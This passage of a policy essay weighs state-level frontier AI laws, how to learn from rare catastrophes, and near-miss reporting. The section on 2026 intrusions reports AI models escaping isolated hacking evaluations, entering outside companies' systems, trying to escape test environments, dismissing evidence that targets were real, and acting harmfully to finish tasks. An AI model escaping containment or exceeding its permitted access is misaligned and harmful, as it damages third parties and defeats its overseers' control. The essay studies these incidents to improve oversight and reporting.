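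If *p* = 0.5 and *k* = 0.3, a state on its own would experiment, since its expected gain of 0.5 exceeds the cost. But if an identical state next door is already experimenting, a second trial helps only if it succeeds and the neighbor's fails, which has probability *p*(1 − *p*), or 0.25. This is less than the cost, so the second state waits. The second trial would still have been worth running for the two states together, because both could have used its result, for a combined expected gain of 0.5.

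A state has more reason to run its own trial if its neighbor's policy would suit it badly. Let *D* be the extra cost to a state of living with the neighbor's policy instead of its own. If both trials succeed, which happens with probability *p*², the state's own success saves it *D*. It therefore experiments if

*p*²*D* + *p*(1 − *p*) ≥ *k*.

With the numbers above, *D* has to be at least 0.2. If the states' natural differences make it only 0.1, each can still get the other to experiment by making its own policy less attractive to copy. Both therefore move their trials away from what the other would want until *D* reaches 0.2, though this makes each policy suit its own residents less well. It would be efficient for the states to move their trials closer together instead. If the harm from a bad fit rises with the square of the distance, each should move a quarter of the way toward the other's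 favorite, so that both could use whichever trial succeeded.

In Callander and Harstad's remedy, which they call a policy tournament, a central government lets the states experiment and later imposes one policy on all of them. Each state wants its own policy to win, so it has a reason to experiment and to choose a policy the others could accept. The drawback is that some state has to adopt a policy that fits it less well. The tournament can also discourage experiments if they succeed more than half the time, because a state may then expect even a successful policy to lose to a rival's successful one.

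Even if this theory is right, state laboratories may sometimes work. Callander and Harstad themselves cite evidence that successful policies spread between similar American states, and a computer simulation in which separate searchers did better than a central one on moderately complex problems. But they also point out that a trial that poses no risk to the rest of the country may not benefit it either.

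### From SB 1047 to SB 315

The sequence of frontier AI laws began with the strictest bill, SB 1047, which California state senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024. According to Phillips-Robins and Singer's *The State of State AI Law* (2025), no earlier state or national bill had focused on extreme risks from frontier models. SB 1047 would have made developers liable if their models caused or materially enabled "critical harms". It would also have required developers to build in a way to shut a model down completely, and cloud companies to monitor customers who were developing AI.

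Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting that it covered only the largest and most expensive models and so could give the public a false sense of security. He also commissioned advice from experts, which led to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) by the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models. CSIS notes that the report stressed transparency and also suggested outside evaluations and whistleblower protections.

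Wiener's next bill, SB 53, dropped liability, the shutdown duty and the monitoring of cloud customers. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and to summarize their assessment of catastrophic risks before releasing a new model. They must also report serious incidents and give employees a confidential way to raise concerns. A July 2025 amendment added a duty to hire outside evaluators, but legislators removed it before the final vote. Newsom signed the bill on September 29, 2025.

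New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in June 2025. As passed, it barred developers from releasing a model in New York if doing so created an unreasonable risk of an incident with more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Fines could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December on condition that the legislature amend it. The amendment, which became law in March 2026, removed the ban on risky releases, cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million, and adopted most of California's text. Botero and Zweifel-Keegan's *The new frontier* calls this a rapid example of the "Sacramento Effect", a state-level counterpart to the Brussels effect.

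Illinois then used the same template in SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, but added a requirement that frontier developers hire an independent auditor every year. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) identifies it as the first state law with this requirement.

| Bill or law | Main target | Deadline for reporting a serious incident | Annual outside audit | Status |
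|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost above $100 million | 72 hours | Yes | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| California SB 53 | Developers with a model above 10²⁶ operations and yearly revenue above $500 million | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | No | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act, June 2025 text | Developers that have spent at least $100 million on training | 72 hours | No | Amended before it took effect |
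| New York RAISE Act, amended | Same as SB 53 | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | No | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same as SB 53 | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Yes, from January 2028 | Takes effect in stages from January 2027 |

In the three enacted laws, smaller companies with a model above the computing threshold have lighter duties, which include incident reporting.

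The Illinois audit is fairly demanding on paper. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) says the auditor must have experience with experts in frontier model safety and no financial interest in the developer. The developer must show the auditor unredacted versions of the documents it publishes under the law. It must also publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says a developer can sometimes follow an equivalent federal standard instead, but only if that standard requires audits at least as rigorous.

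### A model trained once and sold everywhere

The enacted laws differ enough to raise useful questions. A three-day reporting deadline might bring earlier warnings than a fifteen-day one, or it might bring hasty reports that companies later have to correct. Outside audits might uncover dangers that developers have missed. New York's law, unlike the other two states' laws, doesn't specifically protect whistleblowers, so researchers could study whether employees there speak up less.

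The harder condition to meet is that companies' behavior should differ with the rules. In the administrative law blog Notice & Comment, Kevin Frazier contrasts frontier models with pork. A farmer can build new pens for pigs whose meat will go to California and keep the old pens for the rest. An AI developer can't feasibly train one model for California and another for everybody else, since each training run may take months and a huge amount of computing power. Any change to training made because of one state's law therefore reaches users in every state. Most of the duties in these laws concern paperwork and procedures rather than training, but Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* expects companies to keep those the same in every state too.

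If the Illinois audits lead OpenAI to handle its models more carefully, people in Texas will benefit as much as people in Illinois, leaving no unaudited state for comparison. Harmful effects spread in the same way. Nicastro (2025), in *Strangling AI, One State at a Time*, quotes the policy analyst Neil Chilson on this point: "Once the fumes escape the hood, it's no longer an experiment." If one state's rule delays a useful model or makes it worse, the whole country is affected, and Brandeis's assurance about risk no longer holds.

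National laws differ more than state laws do, but the same problem arises. California makes developers publish their safety frameworks, for instance, while the EU lets them submit theirs privately. The leading American companies sell in both places, so their behavior reflects both regimes. Meta's refusal to sign the Code creates a difference between companies, but if its models later caused more or fewer incidents than Google's, the cause could be whatever made Meta refuse rather than the lack of a signature.

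Researchers could compare the same companies before and after a law takes effect, but in 2026 the models also improved greatly, the EU gained its enforcement powers, and the White House set up its own testing scheme. These overlapping events made it hard to tell why a developer had changed its conduct.

There are also very few companies to compare. Brookings estimates that SB 53 covers five to eight. If a regulator randomly chose three of six developers for outside audits, the strongest evidence that audits reduce serious incidents would be for each audited company to have fewer than any of the other three. There are 20 ways to choose three companies from six, so this result would occur by chance one time in 20 even if audits did nothing. States can't run even this trial, because they don't choose at random which companies their laws will cover.

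### What the reports could measure

Outsiders currently disagree about which models the laws cover. Brookings wrote that no existing model had passed 10²⁶ operations. CSIS, using estimates from the research group Epoch AI, counted three that had as of May 2026, two from xAI and one from OpenAI. Developers often keep their training figures secret, so outsiders have to estimate them.

The most important outcome is whether a law prevents catastrophes, but these are too rare to compare their rates under different laws. Officials could instead count smaller incidents, or record how many serious flaws auditors find and how quickly developers fix them. But a rise in reported incidents may mean either that models have become more dangerous or that companies are reporting more honestly. The estimate of dolphins killed by tuna fleets likewise jumped once observation became reliable.

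Supporters of the state laws can fairly reply that the laws aim to produce this sort of information. John Bailey's American Enterprise Institute report *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can follow. Brookings describes SB 53 as a way to build the evidence that future regulation will need, but leaves open whether companies will file useful reports or boilerplate.

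The Illinois audits may be the most informative, because they allow a comparison within each company. A developer will first describe its own safeguards, and an outsider will then check whether it follows them. If auditors keep finding serious problems that developers' own reports left out, legislators elsewhere will have a good reason to require audits, even without a control group. The value of this evidence will depend on how good the auditors are and how much they can say in public, and none of it will be available before 2028.

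### Laboratories or contagion

The laws most clearly fail the last condition, that revision follows the results. SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. That same month, New York's legislators introduced the amendment that copied most of it, and in June the Illinois legislature sent its own version to the governor. California had produced almost no results for either state to study.

Legislators and governors had also removed the strictest ideas before anyone could try them. SB 1047 never became law, so nobody learned from it whether liability makes developers more careful. Nobody learned in New York whether a ban on unreasonably risky releases would have stopped any. Legislators did learn which provisions companies would fight and which a governor would sign. This helps them draft bills, but an unpopular rule may still be the one that prevents a disaster.

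CSIS nevertheless argues that the states served as laboratories. They tried various approaches, the most demanding ones failed to win support, and more modest ones survived. Legislators learned from each other and dropped controversial provisions. The surviving duties then influenced the Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft bill that two members of the House released in June 2026. The draft uses the same core duties and would displace state laws on AI development for three years.

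On this account, the states tested whether a frontier AI law could pass and whether its text was clear enough for companies to follow. That is useful to Congress, which can now borrow definitions that three legislatures and many lawyers have examined. OpenAI calls this route to a national standard "reverse federalism", according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. But an experiment with a law also has to find out whether the law works.

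CSIS itself suggests that the final version of SB 53 may have created a "lock-in effect", after which other states moved quickly toward the same text. It also traces much of the agreement to a small group of people. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported SB 1047 and then chaired a working group on the EU's Code of Practice. The Stanford researcher Rishi Bommasani co-wrote the California expert report and vice-chaired another of the Code's working groups. If several laws contain the same duty because the same people advised on all of them, their agreement is weaker evidence for that duty than if the legislatures had arrived at it separately.

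*AI Policy Contagion*, from R Street, a think tank that opposes most new AI regulation, argues that states copy each other's mistakes before they understand them. In May 2024, Colorado passed a law against discrimination by AI systems, though its governor warned when he signed it that complying would be complex. Colorado's legislators then spent almost two years trying to scale back and postpone the law, while legislators in other states, including Texas and South Carolina, promoted similar bills. California passed a rule on labeling AI-generated content, and Governor Newsom asked for changes before it took effect. By then the idea had spread to New York, Florida and Virginia.

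R Street is right about the timing, but its examples don't show that the copied rules were bad. Colorado's legislators kept postponing the law they had second thoughts about, so their doubts, like the copying, were based on predictions. Frontier AI legislators may also have had good reasons to copy early. A common text saves companies money and spares a small state the expense of drafting a technical law from scratch. But by copying, the states gave up much of the variety they could have learned from.

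Callander and Harstad's tournament model doesn't quite fit these events either. It predicts that states will choose different policies to discourage free riding, or compete to offer Congress a tested policy. Instead, states adopted similar laws before testing any of them. One likely reason, which the model leaves out, is that developers can object to any state that departs from the common text. The model also assumes that the central government can see which trials succeeded. If Congress adopted the common text now, it would be choosing a text for how often it had passed rather than for its results. Illinois would be the main exception, because its audits depart from the common text. A federal law that displaced the audits before 2028 would prevent that trial from starting.

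### Trials run from the center

Decentralization isn't necessary for experiments. Cai and Treisman point out that a central government can try different policies in different regions, and many do. In China, 98 central ministries and commissions began 633 policy experiments between 1980 and 2020, according to a database that Wang and Yang (2021) built from 19,812 government documents for *Policy Experimentation in China*.

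A Chinese ministry usually publishes guidelines and selects some provinces, which in turn select cities or counties. Each site writes its own plan for the policy. If the ministry likes the results, it may run another wave of trials, name some sites as models, and eventually make the policy national. If it doesn't, the trial usually just stops spreading, and ministries rarely cancel one formally. China tested carbon trading and agricultural disaster insurance this way. The central government therefore provides deliberate differences between places, someone responsible for comparing them, and the power to act on the comparison, all of which American states lack.

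Wang and Yang nevertheless found serious bias in site selection. The government wanted representative sites, but more than 80 percent of the experiments took place in sites that were richer than those left out. Nearly half of this bias came from officials' incentives. Local politicians with good prospects of promotion were more eager to take part, and ministers' political connections affected which sites they chose.

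Officials also tried harder during a trial than afterward. Local governments spent almost 5 percent more in the policy area being tested, but this increase didn't appear when the policy went national. A policy could therefore look good because a rich city with an ambitious mayor had put extra money into it.

The central government did not fully correct for either bias. Wang and Yang found that policies were significantly more likely to become national when their trial sites received unexpected income from land, even though that income was unrelated to the quality of the policies. After the national launch, places that resembled the original sites gained substantially more than the rest.

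So a powerful central government can run many experiments and still misread the results. American states may do better in one respect, since Wang and Yang cite research that found only limited selection of this kind among the states that lead in adopting new policies. A national AI agency would also face a version of Rose-Ackerman's problem, because officials who had promoted a rule wouldn't want a trial to show that it failed.

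An agency overseeing frontier developers could avoid some of these biases by selecting at random, and it could work around the small number of companies by comparing releases. If developers submitted 40 new models and major updates in a year, the agency could randomly pick 20 for a second team of outside testers, then count the serious flaws that the second team found and the first one missed. It could also have two teams test the same model with different methods. Neither trial needs a separate version of the model for each territory, and both would produce results within months.

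The agency would need the power to assign tests, access to the models, and permission to publish its findings. The federal government could create such an agency, and so could California, where most of the leading American developers are based. Several states could also share the work, with one requiring the second test and another paying researchers to compare the results. Someone would have to decide beforehand what the tests were meant to find out.

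## Learning when catastrophes are rare and irreversible

The number of flaws testers find is only an indirect measure of what people care about most, whether a rule prevents catastrophes. Counting the catastrophes under each rule can't settle that for the gravest harms from frontier AI, because they are too rare and the first might be irreparable. Experimentalists themselves warn that their method is unlikely to work well where harms are severe and irreversible and other supports are missing.

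### What a clean record shows

Suppose that three governments regulate frontier developers differently and that none has a catastrophe in two years. Together they have six regime-years of experience, where a regime-year is one year under one set of rules. A standard statistical rule shows how little this proves. If none of *n* patients has had a complication, a surgeon can be 95 percent confident that the chance of one is at most about 3/*n*. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), which urges surgeons to learn the rule, credits it to a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley.

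This "rule of three" also works for events that occur at random over time. If catastrophes happen at an average rate of *r* a year, the chance of seeing none in *T* years is e^(−*rT*), which drops to 5 percent when *rT* is about 3. With six years of experience, the highest rate that still fits the record is therefore about 3/6, or 0.5 a year. The three governments could have had a clean record even if their rules allowed a catastrophe every other year.

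Almost everyone would doubt that the rate is so high, but their reasons would come from what they know about the technology, because the record can't show that the rate is lower. Winkler, Smith and Fryback argue in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that such outside knowledge is especially valuable when the event has not yet occurred, and that analysts should use all of it.

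Experts start from very different beliefs about how often frontier AI will cause catastrophes, and a few years without one would do little to settle the disagreement. Suppose an official gives even odds to two rates, 0.1 catastrophes a year and 0.001. Six years without a catastrophe would lower the probability of the higher rate only from 50 percent to 36 percent. A catastrophe in the seventh year would raise it to about 98 percent and settle the argument, but that is the event everybody wants to prevent.

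Nuclear power has a much longer record, but that record took a long time to become useful. In his mid-1980s essay *Science and Its Limits*, the physicist Alvin Weinberg recounts that a 1975 study put the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year. The core melt at Three Mile Island came after only 700 reactor-years. Reactors of the same general type then ran for another 1,500 reactor-years without a melt. Even if the true rate had been 1 in 1,000, twenty times the original estimate, the chance of no melt in that period would have been 22 percent.

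Weinberg expected this uncertainty to shrink over time. If 500 reactors ran until 2000 without another melt, people could be 95 percent confident that the rate was no higher than 1 in 3,000. Downer and Ramana (2020), in *Empires built on sand*, are less hopeful, because reactors are few and their designs differ. The maker of the AP1000, a newer design, claims a core melt only once in 2.4 million years, but Downer and Ramana note that demonstrating reliability of that order would take thousands of years of operation. Learning from experience is even harder with frontier AI than with reactors, because developers replace their models within months, and a safe record with one model is weak evidence that the next will be safe.

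### How long a fair comparison would take

Ranking two rules takes even more experience than putting a limit on one. Suppose that one rule allows 0.01 catastrophes a year and its rival allows 0.005, so the rival is twice as good. To discover this from outcomes alone, researchers would need to observe each rule for *T* years, where *a* and *b* are the two rates:

*T* = (1.96 + 0.84)²(*a* + *b*) / (*a* − *b*)²

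The expected gap between the two counts after *T* years is (*a* − *b*)*T*, but the actual gap will vary by chance. For random events like these, the variance of a count equals its expected value, and the variances of two independent counts add. The gap therefore has a standard deviation of √((*a* + *b*)*T*).

If the rules were equally good, luck would produce a gap of more than 1.96 standard deviations only 5 percent of the time, so researchers count a gap that large as evidence of a real difference. For them to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, the expected gap must be another 0.84 standard deviations larger, or 2.8 in total. Setting (*a* − *b*)*T* equal to 2.8 standard deviations and solving for *T* gives the formula.

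At these rates, the researchers would need about 4,700 years of observation under each rule. With ten jurisdictions, five under each rule, that would take about 940 calendar years. They should expect about 47 catastrophes under the worse rule and 24 under the better one, or some 70 in total, before they could tell which rule is better.

A bigger difference is easier to detect. If one rule allowed 0.1 catastrophes a year and the other 0.01, the formula gives roughly 106 years per rule. But if a rule allowed a catastrophe every decade, people would want to abandon it long before a century had passed.

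### When one failure harms everyone

Louis Brandeis argued that a courageous state could try experiments without risk to the rest of the country. If ten regimes each have a 1 percent chance of a catastrophe in a given year, and the chances are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6 percent. If the damage stays local, the other nine regimes can learn from the failure, but an engineered epidemic would harm all ten, even if nine had chosen safer rules.

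Ten developers under a single rule would also run a total risk of 9.6 percent if that rule left each of them with a 1 percent chance of catastrophe, so having ten regulators does not in itself add risk. Rival rules add risk if some are worse than the rule that everyone would otherwise have followed, or if they let in developers whom a single rule would have kept out.

It also matters how much a central authority knows. Suppose a good rule leaves each developer with a 0.1 percent chance of a catastrophe in a given year and a bad one leaves each with 1.9 percent, but nobody can tell them apart. If the authority picks one at random for all ten developers, the average chance of a catastrophe is 9.2 percent. If five developers follow each rule, it is 9.6 percent. So when everyone is equally ignorant, variety adds very little danger, but it doesn't protect anyone from a wrong guess either. Its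 main advantage would have to be helping people learn which rule is bad, and they can't learn that in time by counting catastrophes.

Rare and irreversible catastrophes are a serious problem for arguments that generalize from Elinor Ostrom's water users, who could see seawater entering their groundwater basin while they still had time to debate what to do. Wiener (2016) observes in *The tragedy of the uncommons* that societies can overcome the overuse of a shared resource if they learn through experience to act together, but argues that rare catastrophic risks are a different type of problem, which people misperceive and mismanage for psychological and political reasons.

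### What it is worth to wait

Irreversibility makes it valuable to keep options open. Suppose a developer is deciding whether to publish a model's weights, the numbers needed to run it. There is a 90 percent chance that the model is safe and publishing it brings 10 units of benefit, and a 10 percent chance that it is dangerous and publishing it does 60 units of damage. Publishing now has an expected value of 9 − 6, or 3 units, so it looks worthwhile.

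Now suppose that another year of testing would reveal whether the model is dangerous, but the delay would reduce the benefit from 10 to 9. The developer would publish only if the model turned out to be safe, so waiting has an expected value of 0.9 × 9, or 8.1. That is 5.1 units more than the expected value of publishing now. Economists call this kind of gain option value.

If the developer could withdraw the model at the first sign of trouble, and so lose only 5 units from a mistake, publishing now would be worth 9 − 0.5, or 8.5, and waiting would be the worse choice. A company that runs a model on its own computers can come fairly close to this by switching the model off, but not once it has published the weights.

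Option value favors delay only in some cases. In the example, waiting is worthwhile only because the tests are informative and the developer loses little by delaying. If a year of testing taught the developer nothing, it would face the same gamble a year later with less to gain. Delay can also close options, for example when a patient dies before an AI system has helped find a treatment, or when a less careful developer publishes first. Rules can be hard to reverse too, so a supporter of many overseers could fairly say that a central authority should keep its own options open by not fixing a detailed rule for everyone before it knows what works.

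### Near misses in the air and at sea

Defenders of experiments can reasonably reply to the 4,700-year figure that people can learn from near misses. If near misses are a hundred times as common as catastrophes, the two rates in the example become 1 and 0.5 a year, and the formula gives 47 years. Ten jurisdictions could finish the comparison in less than ten calendar years. Researchers would still need about 70 events, but these would be near misses instead of disasters.

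Organizations can also learn more from each event. In *Learning from samples of one or fewer*, March, Sproull and Tamuz (1991) examined how organizations use infrequent events to interpret history. The Flight Safety Foundation's *LAO Concept Note 1* (2022) draws on their work in advising organizations to treat a unique event as a detailed story instead of a single data point. Investigators of one near collision might find a misleading chart, a tired controller and an ambiguous instruction, and correct all three. March and colleagues cautioned that the methods they had observed don't guarantee valid knowledge, or even agreement about what happened.

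Commercial aviation depends heavily on this kind of learning because it now has few accidents to study. In December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had narrowly missed the same mountain after the same misunderstanding about when to descend. That airline warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached the crew that crashed.

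The US government responded with the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which began in 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others use it to confidentially report mistakes and hazards. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aviation, pays for the system, but NASA runs it, removes the names from reports, and sends warnings to the whole industry. The FAA generally doesn't penalize people for unintentional violations that they report promptly, though this protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. Other fields have copied the idea. *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004), a volume from the US National Academies, gives the example of a reporting system for patient safety.

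Offshore oil shows how incident reporting can work when no single company understands the danger. Sabel, Herrigel and Kristensen (2018), in *Regulation under Uncertainty*, studied Norway's oil and gas industry and its regulator, the Petroleum Safety Authority. Independent firms supply different parts of an installation, and the parts can combine into a hazard that none of the firms intended or noticed. The regulator doesn't know what to look for either, so it has to make the firms search their own practices for hazards. Since they will miss some, it also has to make sure that they do the following:

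1. Record failures that could be precursors to a catastrophe.
2. Trace the root causes and correct them.
3. Alert others in similar situations.
4. Protect current operations and update the design requirements for the next generation of equipment.

This is the experimentalist cycle, which Sabel helped to devise, with failures in place of policy results. It is a better answer to the objection about rare events than a comparison of state laws, because one well-investigated failure can improve a rule without any statistical test. But overseers still need to be connected, because many people observe the hazards and a central body has to receive their reports and pass them on. Norway's industry has a national regulator, and the American aviation system sends its reports to a single collector.

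### The intrusions of 2026

Frontier AI also had a series of such events in 2026. In July, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of several models that it meant to keep isolated from the internet. The models got out and entered Hugging Face's systems and parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16 without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI identified its own models as the source five days later, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. In August, OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

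The announcement led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that staff reviewed 141,006 test runs and found that its Claude models had entered the systems of three organizations. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding between the company and an outside testing partner. In August the company found a fourth case, from January.

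Meta's models were involved in a similar incident, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had entered three companies' systems. The UK's AI Security Institute disclosed on August 4 that a Claude model had taken unauthorized actions during one of the institute's tests. In that case, the testers had given the model internet access on purpose.

These incidents did real but limited damage. They are a useful test of the near-miss argument, which holds only if people notice, report and share near misses, and if near misses have the same causes as catastrophes.

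### Who noticed, who reported, who shared

The incidents were hard to notice. Hugging Face caught the intruder, but the two organizations that Anthropic was first able to reach had detected nothing. At OpenAI, one team saw early signs in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July didn't recognize their significance. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, notes that the company let the evaluation run after it had seen models escaping. Anthropic missed the January case in its first search because it overlooked a set of records. The company then scanned about 481 million records and reported in September that it had found no other case as serious as the four.

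The number of known incidents therefore depends on how hard a company looks for them. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of episodes in which models had misbehaved, many of them not yet public. Most weren't known to have caused any harm, and some came from tests in which the company was trying to provoke bad behavior. One Anthropic model, for example, tried to escape its test environment in 1.5 percent of runs, in experiments where it couldn't complete the task otherwise. Companies carry out hundreds of thousands of test runs, so even a low rate of misbehavior produces many incidents. A company that ran fewer tests would have fewer incidents to report without being any safer.

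Incomplete reporting can make the better of two rules look worse. Suppose developers have 100 near misses a year under one rule and report 40 percent of them, while under a better rule they have 50 and report 90 percent. The official figures would be 40 near misses under the first rule and 45 under the second. If reporting rates stayed the same, more years of data would make researchers more confident in the wrong conclusion.

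Developers also have reasons to keep quiet, and at first OpenAI shared little about the hack. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, contrasted Hugging Face's 23-page report with the seven bullet points from OpenAI, whose models had carried out the hack. Fortune (2026) reported that AI executives pressed for more details. OpenAI promised a technical report and published it on August 26, the same day METR and Redwood Research published an independent investigation.

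Once the companies did share information, others used it. Anthropic found its incidents because OpenAI had disclosed one, and Anthropic then encouraged other developers to search their own records. It also paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models and began monitoring its own tests in real time. According to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic now asks outside testers to isolate the model, check the isolation before every evaluation, state exactly what is in bounds, and stop any run that goes out of bounds. OpenAI also tightened isolation and monitoring, and in September it paused training of its most capable models.

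This is quite good evidence for the near-miss argument. Within about six weeks of OpenAI's announcement, at least one competitor had found hidden failures of its own and changed how it and its partners ran tests. But the lesson spread without needing an official reporting system, through public statements that companies chose to make under pressure from a victim that had already gone public. A developer whose models had entered an unsuspecting company's systems could have said nothing.

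### Whether near misses have the causes of catastrophes

The fourth premise is the hardest to check. Hospitals find near misses harder to grasp and learn from than harmful events, according to *Near-miss organizational learning in nursing within a tertiary hospital*, even though near misses happen more often. In AI, too, people can agree that something went wrong but disagree about what it was.

In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' training, because the models appeared to believe they were in a simulation. Within six weeks, in September, it concluded that two of the models' tendencies had contributed. The models explained away evidence that the systems they had reached were real, and they were willing to do harm to finish a task. Anthropic admitted that it had relied too much on the models' stated beliefs. Better isolation,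 the remedy under the first diagnosis, would leave these tendencies in place. If they could one day cause a catastrophe, only the second diagnosis would help prevent it.

According to Mills, some at OpenAI saw the Hugging Face incident as a one-off caused by unusual testing conditions. They may be right, but the history of nuclear power is a reason for caution. *Disowning Fukushima* (Downer, 2013) examines how nuclear authorities defended their risk estimates after the 2011 meltdowns in Japan. Before the accident, an often-cited estimate was one severe accident per reactor every 100,000 years. Afterward, experts and officials argued that the accident didn't discredit such calculations, much as people had treated earlier accidents at Windscale, Three Mile Island and Chernobyl as exceptions. Any of these explanations might be partly true, since reactors do differ, but an industry that treats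 every failure as an exception can never learn that its general method is wrong.

Looking for someone to blame also makes it harder to learn from incidents. *Learning from incidents and incident reporting* (2016), a study of a Belgian nuclear research center, found that a reporting system focused on causes and culprits removed opportunities for staff to learn together.

Both problems are reasons to have several bodies interpret the same incident, which is an advantage of decentralized oversight. A developer wants its failures to look minor and easily repaired, and a regulator may want to defend the rule it wrote. METR, which agreed with Anthropic to investigate all four cases, has less reason to favor either account. For this purpose, the best arrangement is partly centralized, with one shared record of incidents and several independent bodies interpreting it.

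Some catastrophes have no informative near misses. Models that break out of tests are evidence about loss of control, but they are little evidence about whether a model could help somebody cause an epidemic, because that depends on a person with bad intentions, who won't report a failed attempt. A rule that halved the number of escapes might leave the risk of an epidemic unchanged. The reduction from 4,700 years to 47 requires near misses to stay a hundred times as common as catastrophes under both rules, and nobody knows the ratio for biological misuse.

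The incidents are also not independent, although the formula assumes they are. All four of Anthropic's cases happened in evaluations built by the same partner. Ofonagoro (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor*, reported that incidents at three developers involved one vendor. Several incidents from one source provide less information than the same number from separate sources. Weinberg cautioned about nuclear risk that analysts can never be certain they have listed every way a system can fail, however careful they are. The same caution applies here, as Anthropic's own tests before release hadn't anticipated these incidents.

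### How far a report travels

State and EU laws set deadlines for reporting serious incidents, but in 2026 it was unclear which events they covered. OpenAI sent the EU a report on the Hugging Face incident. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, doubts that the AI Act required it, and Constantin points out that the Act may not cover the unreleased model that OpenAI blamed. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, argues that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be.

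The Act requires reports on "serious" incidents but does not make it entirely clear how serious they must be. This uncertainty mattered in a later case. Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* quotes a Commission spokesman confirming that OpenAI had filed no formal report on another security incident. The AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with the company.

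The effects of these incidents crossed borders, but no common system brought the reports together. Mills lists a breach of an Australian government website and attempts on US government sites among the episodes involving OpenAI's agents. Hugging Face went to law enforcement, OpenAI went to the AI Office, and the UK institute published its own case. An official who wanted a full account had to assemble it from company blogs and the news.

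An aviation-style system for frontier AI would have to cover tests before release, because most of these incidents happened during such tests. It would also need to accept reports of near misses, and to separate the body that collects reports from the one that imposes fines. Several countries could keep their own laws and still send reports to one shared body. The protection from penalties should have limits, because otherwise a developer could act recklessly and avoid punishment by reporting it.

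### Trials that remain safe

Harms differ in whether society can still correct its rules afterward. A death on the road is irreversible for the victim, but society survives it and sees enough crashes to learn which rules prevent them. Weinberg noted that experts could predict a year's road deaths very well but its serious reactor accidents much less reliably. Most everyday harms from AI are like road accidents, frequent and individually limited, so rival rules can produce the learning their supporters promise. If one state requires clearer warnings on chatbots and its neighbor doesn't, both can track complaints and change course.

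Some trials are still reasonable when the potential harm is irreversible. Governments can agree on a minimum level of protection and experiment above it. One could require a second team of testers and another could require more frequent audits, and neither would have to remove a safeguard to find out whether it was necessary. Governments can also compare ways of detecting danger, for example by hiding known flaws in test models and counting how many each auditor finds.

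Researchers can learn from simulations, which they can repeat as often as they like, instead of waiting for catastrophes. Anthropic simulated part of its most worrying incident. The model that had caused the incident took a severely harmful action in about 80 percent of runs, while two newer models did so in about 30 percent. A dozen runs of each model would be enough to detect a difference that large, whereas catastrophes would require 4,700 years by the same standards. But the newer models acted harmfully only after stating that the situation was simulated, so Anthropic was cautious about inferring what they would do in reality.

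Staged release is another safe kind of trial, provided that the developer can still withdraw the model. It works only while the people in charge are watching and willing to stop the release. The Hugging Face intrusion and Anthropic's four cases all happened during safety tests, so a trial can itself be dangerous. Before a trial starts, somebody has to check that the model can't escape and that a person or a monitor can end the run. Publishing the weights of a model with dangerous capabilities can't meet that condition under any rule, because nobody can end the trial.

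## Overlapping overseers as a safeguard against missed dangers

Several bodies that interpret the same incident can correct each other. Similarly, if one overseer misses a danger in a new model before release, another may catch it. Engineers call this redundancy, which in government means that more than one body can perform the same check. Supporters of decentralized oversight rely on redundancy when they claim that many bodies correct errors. Unlike the claim about rival rules, it doesn't require waiting to see how many catastrophes occur.

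### Landau's airliner

The political scientist Martin Landau made the classic case for duplicated agencies in a 1969 article, *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap*. It opens with a flight on an airliner with a faulty rudder. The pilot later explained that he had landed by using other features of the aircraft, and that all planes have such safety factors. Landau concluded that airliners are reliable because they are so redundant.

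Public administrators mostly wanted to eliminate duplication. Acquisition Talk (2022), a blog on defense procurement, gives the example of the budgeting system that Robert McNamara brought to the Pentagon. Planners listed every weapons project and replaced duplicates, such as separate Navy and Air Force fighters, with a single best solution. Landau thought this saved money only if the planners already knew the best solution. In a passage quoted in Acquisition Talk's *DoD's attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* (2021), he warned that in an organization with the minimum number of parts, "error could not be detected". When two agencies disagree about the same question, observers can tell that at least one of them is wrong.

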